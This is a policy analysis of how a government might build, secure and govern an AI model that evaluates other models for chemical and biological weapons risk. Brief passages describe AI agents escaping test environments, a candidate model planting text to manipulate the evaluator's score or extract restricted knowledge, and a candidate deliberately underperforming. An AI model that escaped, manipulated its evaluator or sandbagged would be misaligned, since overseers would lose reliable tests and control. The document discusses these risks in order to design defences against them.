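Los Alamos National Laboratory's list of uses for Venado includes "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". This could mean many things, and the laboratory didn't report that o3 was examining other models. When it announced the agreement, the laboratory mentioned earlier work with OpenAI in which it helped to assess the reasoning of o1, an older OpenAI model, rather than using a model to assess others.

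OpenAI, a leading developer, has let the government run one of its advanced models on Venado, a classified computer at Los Alamos. An evaluator would need a model that refuses less for several of its jobs, and Los Alamos didn't say whether OpenAI had reduced this model's refusals. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards for testing, so some might agree to provide one for an evaluator. But leaving such a version with the government for years is a bigger commitment than lending it for a short test.

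### NIST's search for companies to host models

CAISI also needs somewhere to run the models it tests. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a notice published on 24 February, NIST asked which companies could host public-weight models for CAISI. It wanted new models available within a few business days of release. The company would have to check that each model worked properly, including when it reasoned or used tools, and add capacity quickly when CAISI needed more. It couldn't keep any data from the tests and would have to charge close to normal industry rates.

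These models were candidates, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST says CAISI evaluated in April 2026. The notice therefore shows that officials thought private companies might be able to run candidates quickly at an ordinary price, but it was only market research and didn't commit the government to buying anything. None of the seven requirements it lists concerns classified work, so it gives little reason to think the same companies could host an evaluator with restricted knowledge. Rosen and Covino's proposal is closer to what an evaluator would need. They want the Energy Department to buy dedicated computing power and negotiate access to advanced commercial models for safety and security research in secure facilities.

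### Whether experts can write down what they know

More computing power won't help if the training data lacks the experts' skill. Their hands-on, or tacit, knowledge would be the hardest part to collect. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the importance of tacit knowledge has been overstated. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who completed complex chemical work, along with earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify what makes technical projects succeed, which they argue language models can put into words. They also questioned three 2024 models about a test case in virology and judged the models' guidance accurate.

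The opposing view is that written guidance isn't enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, says that models can provide worrying information but that turning it into a pathogen would still take laboratory skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with this, since novices with AI models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence is inconclusive. One extremist's success doesn't show how many people would fail at similar work, and an accurate conversation doesn't show that a novice could act on it. But an evaluator can be useful even if they are wrong about attackers, because it only has to judge written advice about the work that an attacker would have to do.

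In the yeast experiment, for example, an experienced technician might tell by touching the flask when the medium is cool enough for yeast. She can write down a safe temperature, which an evaluator can use to grade a candidate's advice. She may find it much harder to describe how she moves her hands to avoid contaminating the flask, but a candidate that only writes text would have the same difficulty. This would no longer hold if candidates could watch people through a camera and correct their technique.

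*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) takes a similar approach to writing questions, treating troubleshooting as a form of tacit knowledge that a written test can cover. It also responds to the objection that materials and equipment are the real obstacle, partly by arguing that automation and outsourcing may make both easier to get.

A government could collect this knowledge by asking specialists to explain failed experiments. Published papers mostly report what worked, while laboratory notebooks also record what went wrong and what researchers tried next. To check whether the explanations helped, officials could train one version of the evaluator with them and one without, then test both on failures that neither had seen. If the first version did no better, either the explanations left out what the specialists know or the model didn't learn it from them.

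### What withheld data changed in Evo 2

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tried a comparison of this kind in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They used Evo 2, a public-weight model that learns from DNA sequences. For safety reasons, its developers had trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. The researchers fine-tuned one version on the kind of data that had been left out and, as a control, another on viruses that infect bacteria.

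The gains were modest. The version with the withheld data predicted unfamiliar viral sequences better than the original did, but its advantage over the control wasn't statistically significant. On a separate prediction task, it did slightly better than chance, while the original and the control did not. A tool that other researchers had built for that task did much better than all three.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Unlike their study of protein models, the experiment therefore can't show how much of the missing ability came back. *ViroBench* (2026) found that a genome model's success at classifying viruses depended more on the range of its training data than on the size of the model. There were exceptions, such as the largest version of Evo 2, which matched or beat some models that specialise in viruses.

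These results suggest that the right data can give a model a skill it lacked, but the gain can be small and a purpose-built tool may still be better. They apply only loosely to a language model that learns from experts' notes. Training on such data would also need a protected setting. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends secure research environments, where approved scientists bring their code to the data. Such environments already exist for health records, but not for large AI training runs.

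### How far behind the evaluator would start

Suppose a government chooses to fine-tune a public-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. Fine-tuning and security approval would take more time, which is assumed here to be six months:

4 months + 6 months = 10 months

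When first deployed, the evaluator would therefore have roughly the general ability that the best closed models had ten months earlier. Its expert training might put it ahead of newer models on some chemistry and biology questions, but it would still reason like an older model.

Six months is a guess, but Los Alamos's experience with Venado suggests that it is reasonable. The laboratory had o3 running on Venado a little over four months after the model's public release, but that was seven months after the agreement with OpenAI. Los Alamos didn't report any further training, which an evaluator would need, and specialists would then have to check the result.

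The four-month figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Interconnects gives a range of three to seven months on Epoch's general index, but cautions that the simple set-ups used for such comparisons give an incomplete picture. Another analysis, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. If the true gap is between three and eight months, the evaluator would start 9 to 14 months behind. None of these estimates is specific to chemistry or biology.

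Actual release dates suggest a slightly longer lag than the ten-month estimate. If work on an evaluator had begun in October 2025 with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, then one of the strongest public-weight models, the evaluator would have been ready in April 2026. Qwen3-235B scores 145.8 on Epoch's index, close to the 147.3 of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 158.2. The evaluator would have started about a year behind. This is only a rough check, because Epoch's margins of error span around ten points for each model.

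The evaluator would fall further behind commercial models after it started work. If those models continued to improve at the same pace and the government replaced its evaluator once a year, the lag would grow from 10 months to 22 before each replacement arrived. With a replacement every six months, it would peak at 16 months. The computing for each new version would be cheap, and the specialists could reuse their training material, but they would have to check each new model's marks. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the NNSA programme that funded Chandler, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need a lasting ability to "consistently retrain" models on its classified data.

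Hosting a commercial model removes the four-month gap between public-weight and closed models, but if approval took as long as it did for o3, the evaluator would still start about four months behind. It would be newer but less specialised than an evaluator built from a public-weight model, because its only restricted knowledge would come from the documents officials gave it.

### Which jobs can tolerate the lag

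The lag matters little for an examiner, because specialists can write the difficult parts of the test into its instructions. In the yeast test, a model from the previous year could still play the student and give the result of the fresh plate when the candidate asked for it. It would become a poor examiner only if it could no longer follow the candidate's replies.

A year-old grader can also work if it has a detailed marking scheme, as long as the candidate's answers stay close to those specialists expected. Officials can update the scheme without retraining the model. An output screener that compares designs with a list of known hazards is just as easy to update, because the list is separate from the model. A screener that predicts what an unfamiliar design would do is more likely to need retraining as scientists collect new data.

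The lag matters most when the evaluator has to solve problems itself. An old reference model will soon score below the candidates, and an old grader may reject a good answer that its marking scheme doesn't cover. For both jobs, a recent commercial model with reduced refusals would probably be better than a specialised model that was a year out of date. Officials could check this before each round of tests by giving both models a set of problems with known answers, including some that depend on restricted knowledge. If the commercial model did better even on the restricted problems, it would be time to retrain or retire the specialised one.

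## Who could use the model, and what could leak

The expertise an expert evaluator model needs is now scattered among specialists, laboratory notebooks and classified files. Training would gather it into one file that a thief could copy. Premise 5 is that the government can secure the model well enough for the model to remove more risk than it adds.

### Four routes to harm

Theft of the weights is the most serious danger, because a government can't recover a stolen copy. The largest model in the nuclear laboratories' unclassified trials took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief can remove a model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. An evaluator would have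 few safeguards to remove, because it has to answer every question.

A terrorist group might steal the evaluator to get help that it can't get from a commercial model. A state with its own weapons scientists needs that help much less, but it might want to know what the evaluator's owner has learned about its programmes. An evaluator trained on intelligence files could give a thief both kinds of information.

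An insider with permission to use the evaluator can misuse it by asking it questions, without stealing anything. The security experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk to AI companies, and governments have had leakers too.

People without direct access to the model could still learn from its evaluations. A developer that submits many versions of a product and receives a score for each will gradually learn what lowers the score.

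The candidate model is also a risk. In 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Even a candidate that stays inside its environment could manipulate the evaluator, which has to read everything the candidate writes, including text meant to change the candidate's score. The candidate could also draw restricted knowledge out of an examiner by asking what a question means. These risks are another reason to run candidates on government computers and keep the transcripts there.

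Building the evaluator wouldn't take the knowledge out of the specialists' heads, so the government would have to guard both that knowledge and the model's weights. The weights might be easier to guard because they are a single file. In a separate report on AI developers' technical know-how, RAND judged that knowledge spread among many people is harder to protect than weights.

### How secure the weights would have to be

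RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
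| 3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

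An evaluator with hazardous knowledge would need at least level 3, because the levels below it aren't designed to stop terrorist organisations or insiders. If it also held intelligence secrets, the government would have to plan for attacks by states, which means level 4 or 5. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Some of its experts thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

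Level 5 is difficult partly because companies need their models online for customers, and RAND didn't think off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. An evaluator has no customers and never needs the internet. RAND also counts on frontier models being very large, often terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. A smaller evaluator would not have that advantage.

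Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a first set of level 5 requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they want AI companies to be able to meet by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough against such an attacker without government help. A government can already issue security clearances and run classified computers, as the US does at Los Alamos, so it would start out much better prepared than a company to protect the model. Its security could still fail, since RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

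Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) covers threats to AI data centres and gaps in their defences, but it was a first public draft in July. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a research programme on protecting model weights, which includes the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

### What each control stops

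No single control covers all four routes, and some of them only slow an attacker down.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Remote theft, and a candidate that tries to reach outside systems | Someone who carries a copy out of the building |
| Vetted staff | People with a known history or outside pressure that makes them a risk | Someone whose circumstances change later |
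| Two-person approval | One insider acting alone | Two insiders who cooperate |
| Logs | Little directly, though they deter misuse and help investigators | Misuse that resembles ordinary work |
| Limits on queries | Copying the model's knowledge in bulk by asking questions | A few well-chosen questions |
| Outputs cut down to a score | Leaks through written answers | Confirmation that an answer is right |

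Thiergart and colleagues combine the first three. They put the weights in an enclave, a separate zone inside a network with no outside connections. Only code that staff have tested and signed can run there, and nobody can program interactively. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and at least one senior custodian must approve any operation on the weights.

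They also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, so that a thief who defeats everything else still can't get the weights out quickly. The draft sets no speed, but a simple calculation shows how well this could work for an evaluator. A file of 130 gigabytes is about 1.04 × 10¹² bits. Through a link limited to 10,000 bits a second, copying it would take:

1.04 × 10¹² / 10,000 = 1.04 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.3 years

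The same link could carry more than 1,000 characters of text a second, far more than the staff could read. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits very useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Disruption is less of a concern here, because an evaluator that returns scores has little to send.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. An evaluator could probably meet the stricter target. Keeping two authorised people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, which requires nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. The specialists who read transcripts don't need access to the weights.

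Logs are useful only if a person or software monitors them. Bloomfield and colleagues, who propose many of the same controls for protecting biological data, suggest using software to look for warning signs, such as a surge of downloads in the week before an employee leaves. They also suggest planting decoys, realistic but false records that no legitimate project would use, so that any access to one raises an alarm. Decoys would be safe among the evaluator's documents but not in its training data, because they would teach it false information.

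None of these measures reliably prevents manipulation by the candidate. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area until automated checks had cleared it, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect text that a sophisticated adversary has written to subvert a model. They leave measures against misbehaving AI models to later versions of the draft. A safer approach is to assume that manipulation will sometimes succeed and limit what the evaluator can do. If it has no tools, no outside connection and no output except a score, a candidate that fools it gets a wrong score, which undermines the test but doesn't release anything dangerous. An examiner is harder to contain because it has to send replies to the candidate.

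### Three levels of access

The government could keep the evaluator to itself, give developers its verdicts, or let outside researchers work with it.

| Who has access | What they see | Main benefit | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff only | Questions, answers and full transcripts | Specialists can check the evaluator's marks | An insider copies or misuses the model |
| Developers who submit a model | A verdict on their own model | They can fix or withhold a dangerous product | Repeated submissions show what the evaluator penalises |
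| Approved outside researchers | Results that staff have checked | Independent evidence of how often the evaluator is wrong | Harmless-looking results add up |

Restricting the evaluator to government staff leaks the least information, but it reduces risk only if officials act on a bad verdict, and in practice that means telling the developer something. A developer given only the verdict would know that its model has a problem but not where, and might not be able to fix it. *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) suggested that designated company employees apply for security clearances so that government and industry could discuss sensitive risks. A cleared employee could then learn which kind of answer had caused the problem, but couldn't explain it to most colleagues.

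Even a short verdict can help an attacker if it becomes public. Hanke and colleagues warn that merely stating that a model provides information on biological weapons might attract people who want it. EBRC recommended withholding red-teaming results until developers have had a chance to fix the tested model and any others that probably share the weakness. That would work for a commercial model but not for one whose weights are already public.

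Outside researchers are the hardest group to accommodate and probably the best placed to find the evaluator's mistakes. They could study it in a *trusted research environment*, a secure setting that releases results only after somebody has checked them. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this kind of setting for sensitive data. Hanke and colleagues would hold any outside partner to security standards similar to the government's own. The rules for such arrangements are still being developed in industry as well. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to work out how outsiders could safely examine companies' most advanced models.

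A cheaper option would be to give researchers a second version of the evaluator, built from the same base model but without the restricted training data. They could measure its errors on ordinary biology, including the yeast test, and look for ways a candidate might manipulate it. They couldn't find errors in the full evaluator's restricted knowledge, so cleared specialists would still have to check that.

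### How much a verdict gives away

Information theory gives an upper limit on what verdicts can reveal. If the evaluator rates each answer at one of four levels, a rating carries at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Ten thousand ratings therefore carry at most 20,000 bits. A common estimate is that ordinary English text carries about one bit per character. A 500-word answer has roughly 3,000 characters including spaces, so:

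20,000 / 3,000 ≈ 7 answers

Ten thousand of the evaluator's ratings reveal at most about as much information as seven written answers. If the evaluator returned 10,000 written answers instead, they could reveal 1,500 times as much.

The real figure would usually be lower, because the limit assumes that all four levels are equally common. If 90% of answers received the lowest rating and the rest were split equally among the other three levels, each rating would carry about 0.63 bits. The whole set of ratings would then carry about as much information as two written answers.

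This limits only the amount of information, and a small amount can greatly help someone who already has most of what they need. Suppose the student in the yeast test has 50 recipes for growth medium and knows that exactly one works. Each takes a night to test. If she tries them in random order, she will need about 25 nights on average.

Now suppose she can ask an evaluator with the error rates used earlier, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, whether each recipe works. On average it will approve between three and four of the 50 recipes, with a 90% chance that the right one is among them. She can test those in a few nights. The 50 yes-or-no answers contained at most 50 bits, about as much as eight or nine words of English, and probably saved her around three weeks. A long essay on yeast nutrition could contain thousands of bits without helping her choose.

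If the recipe were a dangerous design, one confirmation could help an attacker more than pages of text, because it could spare them an experiment that is expensive, slow or likely to attract attention. The better the evaluator is at recognising hazardous answers, the more its confirmation would help them.

The government could reduce this risk by not rating individual answers for outsiders. A single verdict on a whole model, based on hundreds of cases that the developer never sees, reveals almost nothing about any one case. A developer that submitted 20 versions a year and received a four-level verdict on each would learn at most 40 bits of information a year. Outsiders also shouldn't be able to choose what the evaluator marks, since the student benefited because she supplied the recipes herself.

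This protection is hardest to provide when the model screens molecule or protein outputs, because its job is then to judge particular designs. Only government staff should see its ratings of individual designs, and even they should need a second person's approval to run a design that didn't come from a candidate.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers guard their weights because a copy would let a rival skip years of expensive work, while the government guards the knowledge behind its questions. EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* notes that some developers may hesitate to share the code and training data that a proper evaluation needs. EBRC asked the AI Safety Institute to build secure evaluation sandboxes, sealed test environments that would prioritize the security of intellectual property.

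Protecting the evaluator's information has received less attention than protecting the developer's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both parties, and that existing methods do a particularly poor job of protecting the evaluator. A leak of restricted knowledge about biological weapons could be dangerous, not just expensive, as a leak of a company's trade secrets could be.

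*Confidential computing* is the main technical answer. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. It then produces an *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of exactly which program is running there. The developer and the government each check the proof and send in their material encrypted. The test runs inside the protected area, and only the result that both sides agreed on comes out. In a paper on running its own models this way, Anthropic lists isolated memory, attestation and restricted operator access among the technique's guarantees.

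It has worked on a small scale. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot in which the non-profit worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, to run a set of biology questions on an open-source model that stood in for Anthropic's own. Google DeepMind (2026) went further in August with what it calls double-blind evaluation. Until then, it explained, either the testers had to hand over their questions or the developer its weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from private sets belonging to Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks.

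These pilots show that the basic arrangement is practical for a fixed list of questions. Neither pilot attempted to run two large models with secret weights in protected memory and have them hold a conversation, which an evaluator would need. The second pilot used Google's own cloud service, but a government with classified knowledge would probably want the hardware in its own building.

Confidential computing has other limits. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers' commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks on the hardware. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection also depends on the computer's main processor. *AI Security Priorities* describes confidential computing as too weak for some highly sensitive national security settings and proposes dedicated hardware to protect weights. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that the technique can keep data hidden from researchers throughout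 a project, and say this may be impossible.

More fundamentally, attestation proves which program ran, not that the program was safe. Even a perfect enclave will release an agreed result that gives away too much. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes addressing this with a controlled exit that limits how much an evaluator can extract. Its design would also let evaluators examine a model's internal computations without seeing the weights, which might help them spot a candidate that is deliberately underperforming.

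For classified tests, it is still simpler to bring the candidate model into a government facility. Developers then have to trust the government with their weights. Confidential computing could make that easier by letting developers encrypt the weights so that they work only inside an attested enclave on the government's machines.

### Graded controls on biological data

Security for the evaluator has to begin with its training data, because a thief who gets the data can train any public-weight model on it, much as researchers trained Evo 2 on viral sequences that had been withheld from it. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI models contribute to biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

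| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biology | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, hardware keys |
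| BDL-3 | Traits such as how easily viruses that infect humans spread, and how severe the illness is | Approval for each use, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known ones | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

Most of what an evaluator needs for ordinary laboratory troubleshooting would be BDL-0. Government records of experiments on dangerous human viruses could be BDL-3 or BDL-4, depending on what they measured. Intelligence about past attackers that includes no data about the pathogens themselves fits none of the levels, so only its security classification would protect it.

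The specialists' written explanations are harder to classify. Bloomfield and colleagues mostly give examples of sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, but they define each level by what a model could learn from the data, which could also cover prose. Hanke and colleagues explicitly include natural language in their definition of highly sensitive biological data.

The proposal has two large gaps for this purpose. It has levels for pathogens but none for chemistry, so a government would need a second scheme for half of the evaluator's subject. Its legal rules would also apply only to new data, but much restricted knowledge is old. EBRC doubted that anyone could control access to data from publicly funded research, because scientists around the world depend on sharing it. It could more easily imagine controls on data held by national laboratories, although other researchers could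 try to reproduce the results.

Under the scheme, trusted research environments should bar the export of raw weights from models trained on high-hazard data. If a government applied the scheme to its own files anyway, the evaluator would have to stay where the government had trained it, and every candidate model would have to be tested there. The rule would also complicate the federated learning that the nuclear laboratories used, because that method sends weights from site to site.

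### When the evaluator would remove more risk than it adds

Hanke and colleagues advised the Energy Department not to let its resources support models likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal review finds that the benefits outweigh those risks. That advice could apply to an expert evaluator model with the most hazardous knowledge, even though the model's purpose is safety.

Such a review would compare the dangerous models that only the evaluator would catch with the harm a leak would cause. Suppose that over ten years the evaluator catches one dangerous model that specialists with a secret question set would have missed, and that thieves have a 5% chance of getting its weights each year. The chance of at least one theft is then:

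1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The evaluator reduces expected harm if a stolen copy would do less than about two and a half times as much harm as the missed model (1 / 0.40). If better security cuts the yearly chance of theft to 1%, the ten-year chance falls to just under 10%, and the threshold rises to about ten times as much harm. These inputs are invented, and a real review would have to add the risks from insiders and from the verdicts themselves. The hardest input to estimate is how many dangerous models the alternatives would miss.

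It is also unclear whether a stolen evaluator would do more harm than a hazardous commercial model that testing missed. The commercial model would reach many more people, but its developer could monitor its use and withdraw it, unless the weights were public. The stolen evaluator might reach only one group, but that group would have a specialised model with few safeguards and nobody monitoring its use.

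The benefits would outweigh the risks only if the evaluator caught hazards that cleared specialists miss, ran on an isolated network with security of at least level 3, and gave outsiders verdicts only on whole models. Officials would also have to act on those verdicts. The government could reduce the harm from a theft by keeping the most sensitive knowledge out of the weights. If it used a hosted commercial model that saw restricted documents only during tests, a thief who copied the weights would get little more than the developer already had. The documents would still need guarding, but governments have long experience of that. However, this evaluator would be less specialised, so it might miss some of the hazards the government wanted it to find.

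## Who should run it and who should answer for its verdicts

Even an accurate and secure evaluator needs an organisation to run it and an official to defend its results. Premise 6 is that a government can supply both in a way that developers, scientists and other countries would accept. Whether it can depends partly on which organisation holds the model, but more on what follows from a bad verdict, because keeping a product off the market needs far more justification than sending its developer a warning.

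### Five possible hosts

The table compares five kinds of host for an American evaluator. The entries are judgements because none of these organisations is known to have run such an evaluator.

| Host | Expertise | Security | Independence | Developers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body, such as CAISI | Strong on AI testing; borrows many of its scientists | Relies on other agencies for classified work | Weak; sits in a department that promotes business, and the White House can replace its head | Fairly high; companies already lend it unreleased models |
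| Nuclear weapons or defence laboratory | Strong on chemistry, biology and computing | High | Mixed; some laboratories are also partners of AI companies | Moderate |
| Intelligence agency | Knows most about attackers, less about laboratory work | High | Little commercial pressure, but little public scrutiny | Probably low |
| Government-funded independent centre | Can hire AI testers and scientists at market pay | Depends on what the government builds for it | Some distance from both sides, but one main customer | Untested |
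| Licensed private auditor | Can hire AI testers and scientists, but needs clearances for restricted knowledge | Varies | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Probably high |

CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already tests commercial models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think CAISI's technical staff are among the best in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them. In 2026, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have run tests only days before the controls took effect, but its findings apparently had little influence. The decision resulted from a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

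Politics has also affected CAISI directly. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to promote economic growth, and that could conflict with a verdict that costs an American company a lot of money. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department.

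An Energy Department laboratory would have the classified computers and many of the scientists from the start. But the department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so it would be judging firms whose cooperation it wants. A nuclear weapons laboratory is also the host most likely to alarm other countries.

The National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, can protect secrets, but part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems, so a developer with customers abroad might hesitate to hand over its weights. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would still have the NSA review powerful models before release for capabilities that could assist with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's view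 that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

Clearances are a solvable problem because the government already grants them to contractors, but payment is harder to solve. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House proposal, the Great American AI Act, under which the largest developers would hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. But an auditor that depends on a client for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so the licensing body would have to be willing to punish leniency. Rosen and Covino also want the federal government to accredit private auditors, though alongside a stronger CAISI.

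Splitting the work would avoid the worst weakness of each host. A national laboratory could house the computers, intelligence agencies could supply information about threats, and CAISI could run the tests and sign the verdicts. The intelligence agencies would then not control the verdicts, and CAISI would have to explain them to Congress. CAISI can't do this job properly with its present budget and legal status.

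### What a stronger CAISI would need

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded agency called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. CAISI+ would run the most sensitive tests in a facility with no outside network connection, built to RAND's security level 5, and less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers.

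The secure facility could be small. The proposal cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing. At the price of $4 an hour used earlier for an Nvidia H100, running 512 chips for a year would cost:

512 × $4 × 8,760 hours ≈ $18 million

Even at the top of that range, the chips would cost only about a quarter of the lowest annual budget. Most of the money would go on people and security. Security is also the hardest part to achieve. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that CAISI+ couldn't hold developers' weights without an unacceptable risk of theft unless its facility were secure enough.

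CAISI has about $15 million this year: its $10 million budget and half of a two-year loan. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for three years. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a basis in law but only $20 million, less than a third of the minimum for CAISI+. The amount is that low because House rules barred the bill's supporters from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

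The Federation of American Scientists suggests that partnerships with technology companies could cover some of the costs. This would be a poor way to fund an evaluator, because it would be judging the products of companies that help pay for it.

### What a bad verdict would do

If a model fails the test, a government could, in increasing order of severity, inform the developer, require extra safeguards, delay the release or bar it. A harsher response does more harm if the verdict is a false alarm, so officials should be more certain before choosing one.

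Suppose *C* is the cost of acting on a mistaken verdict and *H* is the harm that acting on a correct one would prevent. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the model is hazardous exceeds:

C / (C + H)

The table's costs are invented, and its assumed benefit, $1 billion of prevented harm, is the same for each response. In reality, a warning would prevent less harm than a ban, since the developer might ignore it.

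| Response | Cost if the verdict is wrong | Certainty needed | Suitable appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the developer | $1 million | 0.1% | A written reply |
| Require extra safeguards | $20 million | 2% | Review by officials who didn't run the test |
| Delay release by 30 days | $100 million | 9% | A quick hearing, and a delay that ends automatically |
| Bar release | $5 billion | 83% | A full hearing before an independent body or a court |

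Suppose the evaluator tests 40 models, four of which are hazardous. If it flags 90% of the hazardous models and clears 95% of the harmless ones, it will on average flag 3.6 hazardous models and 1.8 harmless ones. On these figures, about 67% of flagged models are hazardous, which is enough to justify delaying a flagged model but not banning it.

A second evaluator with the same error rates could provide the certainty that a single verdict lacks. If its mistakes were independent of the first evaluator's, a model that both flagged as hazardous would be hazardous about 97% of the time, but requiring both to agree would catch only 81% of hazardous models. Officials could delay a release if one evaluator flags the model, and ban it only if the second does too.

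The certainty needed for a ban depends on the estimate of harm. If a hazardous model would cause $100 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, the certainty needed falls from 83% to about 5%. This is a good argument for caution when a pandemic is possible, but it also means officials could justify almost any ban by claiming a large enough danger. If the basis for the claim were classified, nobody outside the government could challenge it. Congress could limit this discretion by setting the standard of proof for each response in advance.

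Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the review was slow. An automated evaluator would be most useful under a rule like this, but officials under time pressure would also be most tempted to accept its verdicts unchecked.

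Someone also needs to answer for it when the evaluator wrongly clears a hazardous model. In the example, this would happen about once in every hundred models it judged. The developer could then cite the government's approval as evidence that it had acted responsibly. A verdict should therefore list the skills, model version and safeguards that officials tested, and expire when the developer makes a substantial change.

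### How a developer could contest a secret verdict

Suppose the evaluator finds that a candidate model solved a problem that once stopped a real group of attackers, but officials tell the developer only that its model did too well at troubleshooting. The developer may have a good defence, such as a textbook that gives the same advice, but it can't use this defence without knowing which advice led to the finding.

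A US federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem after President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon in 2012. The court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not the classified evidence. A court might apply the same rule to a ban on a model, but this would help the developer only if the unclassified evidence contained the real reasons for the ban. An evaluator trained on restricted knowledge is most valuable when those reasons are missing from the unclassified evidence.

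A reviewer with a security clearance could look at the rest. In some British national security cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who isn't allowed to see it. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person. A cleared biologist who reviewed a verdict for a developer would face much the same restriction and couldn't ask the company's engineers why the model had answered as it did. The government could find such reviewers more easily if it adopted Rosen and Covino's proposal for a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances.

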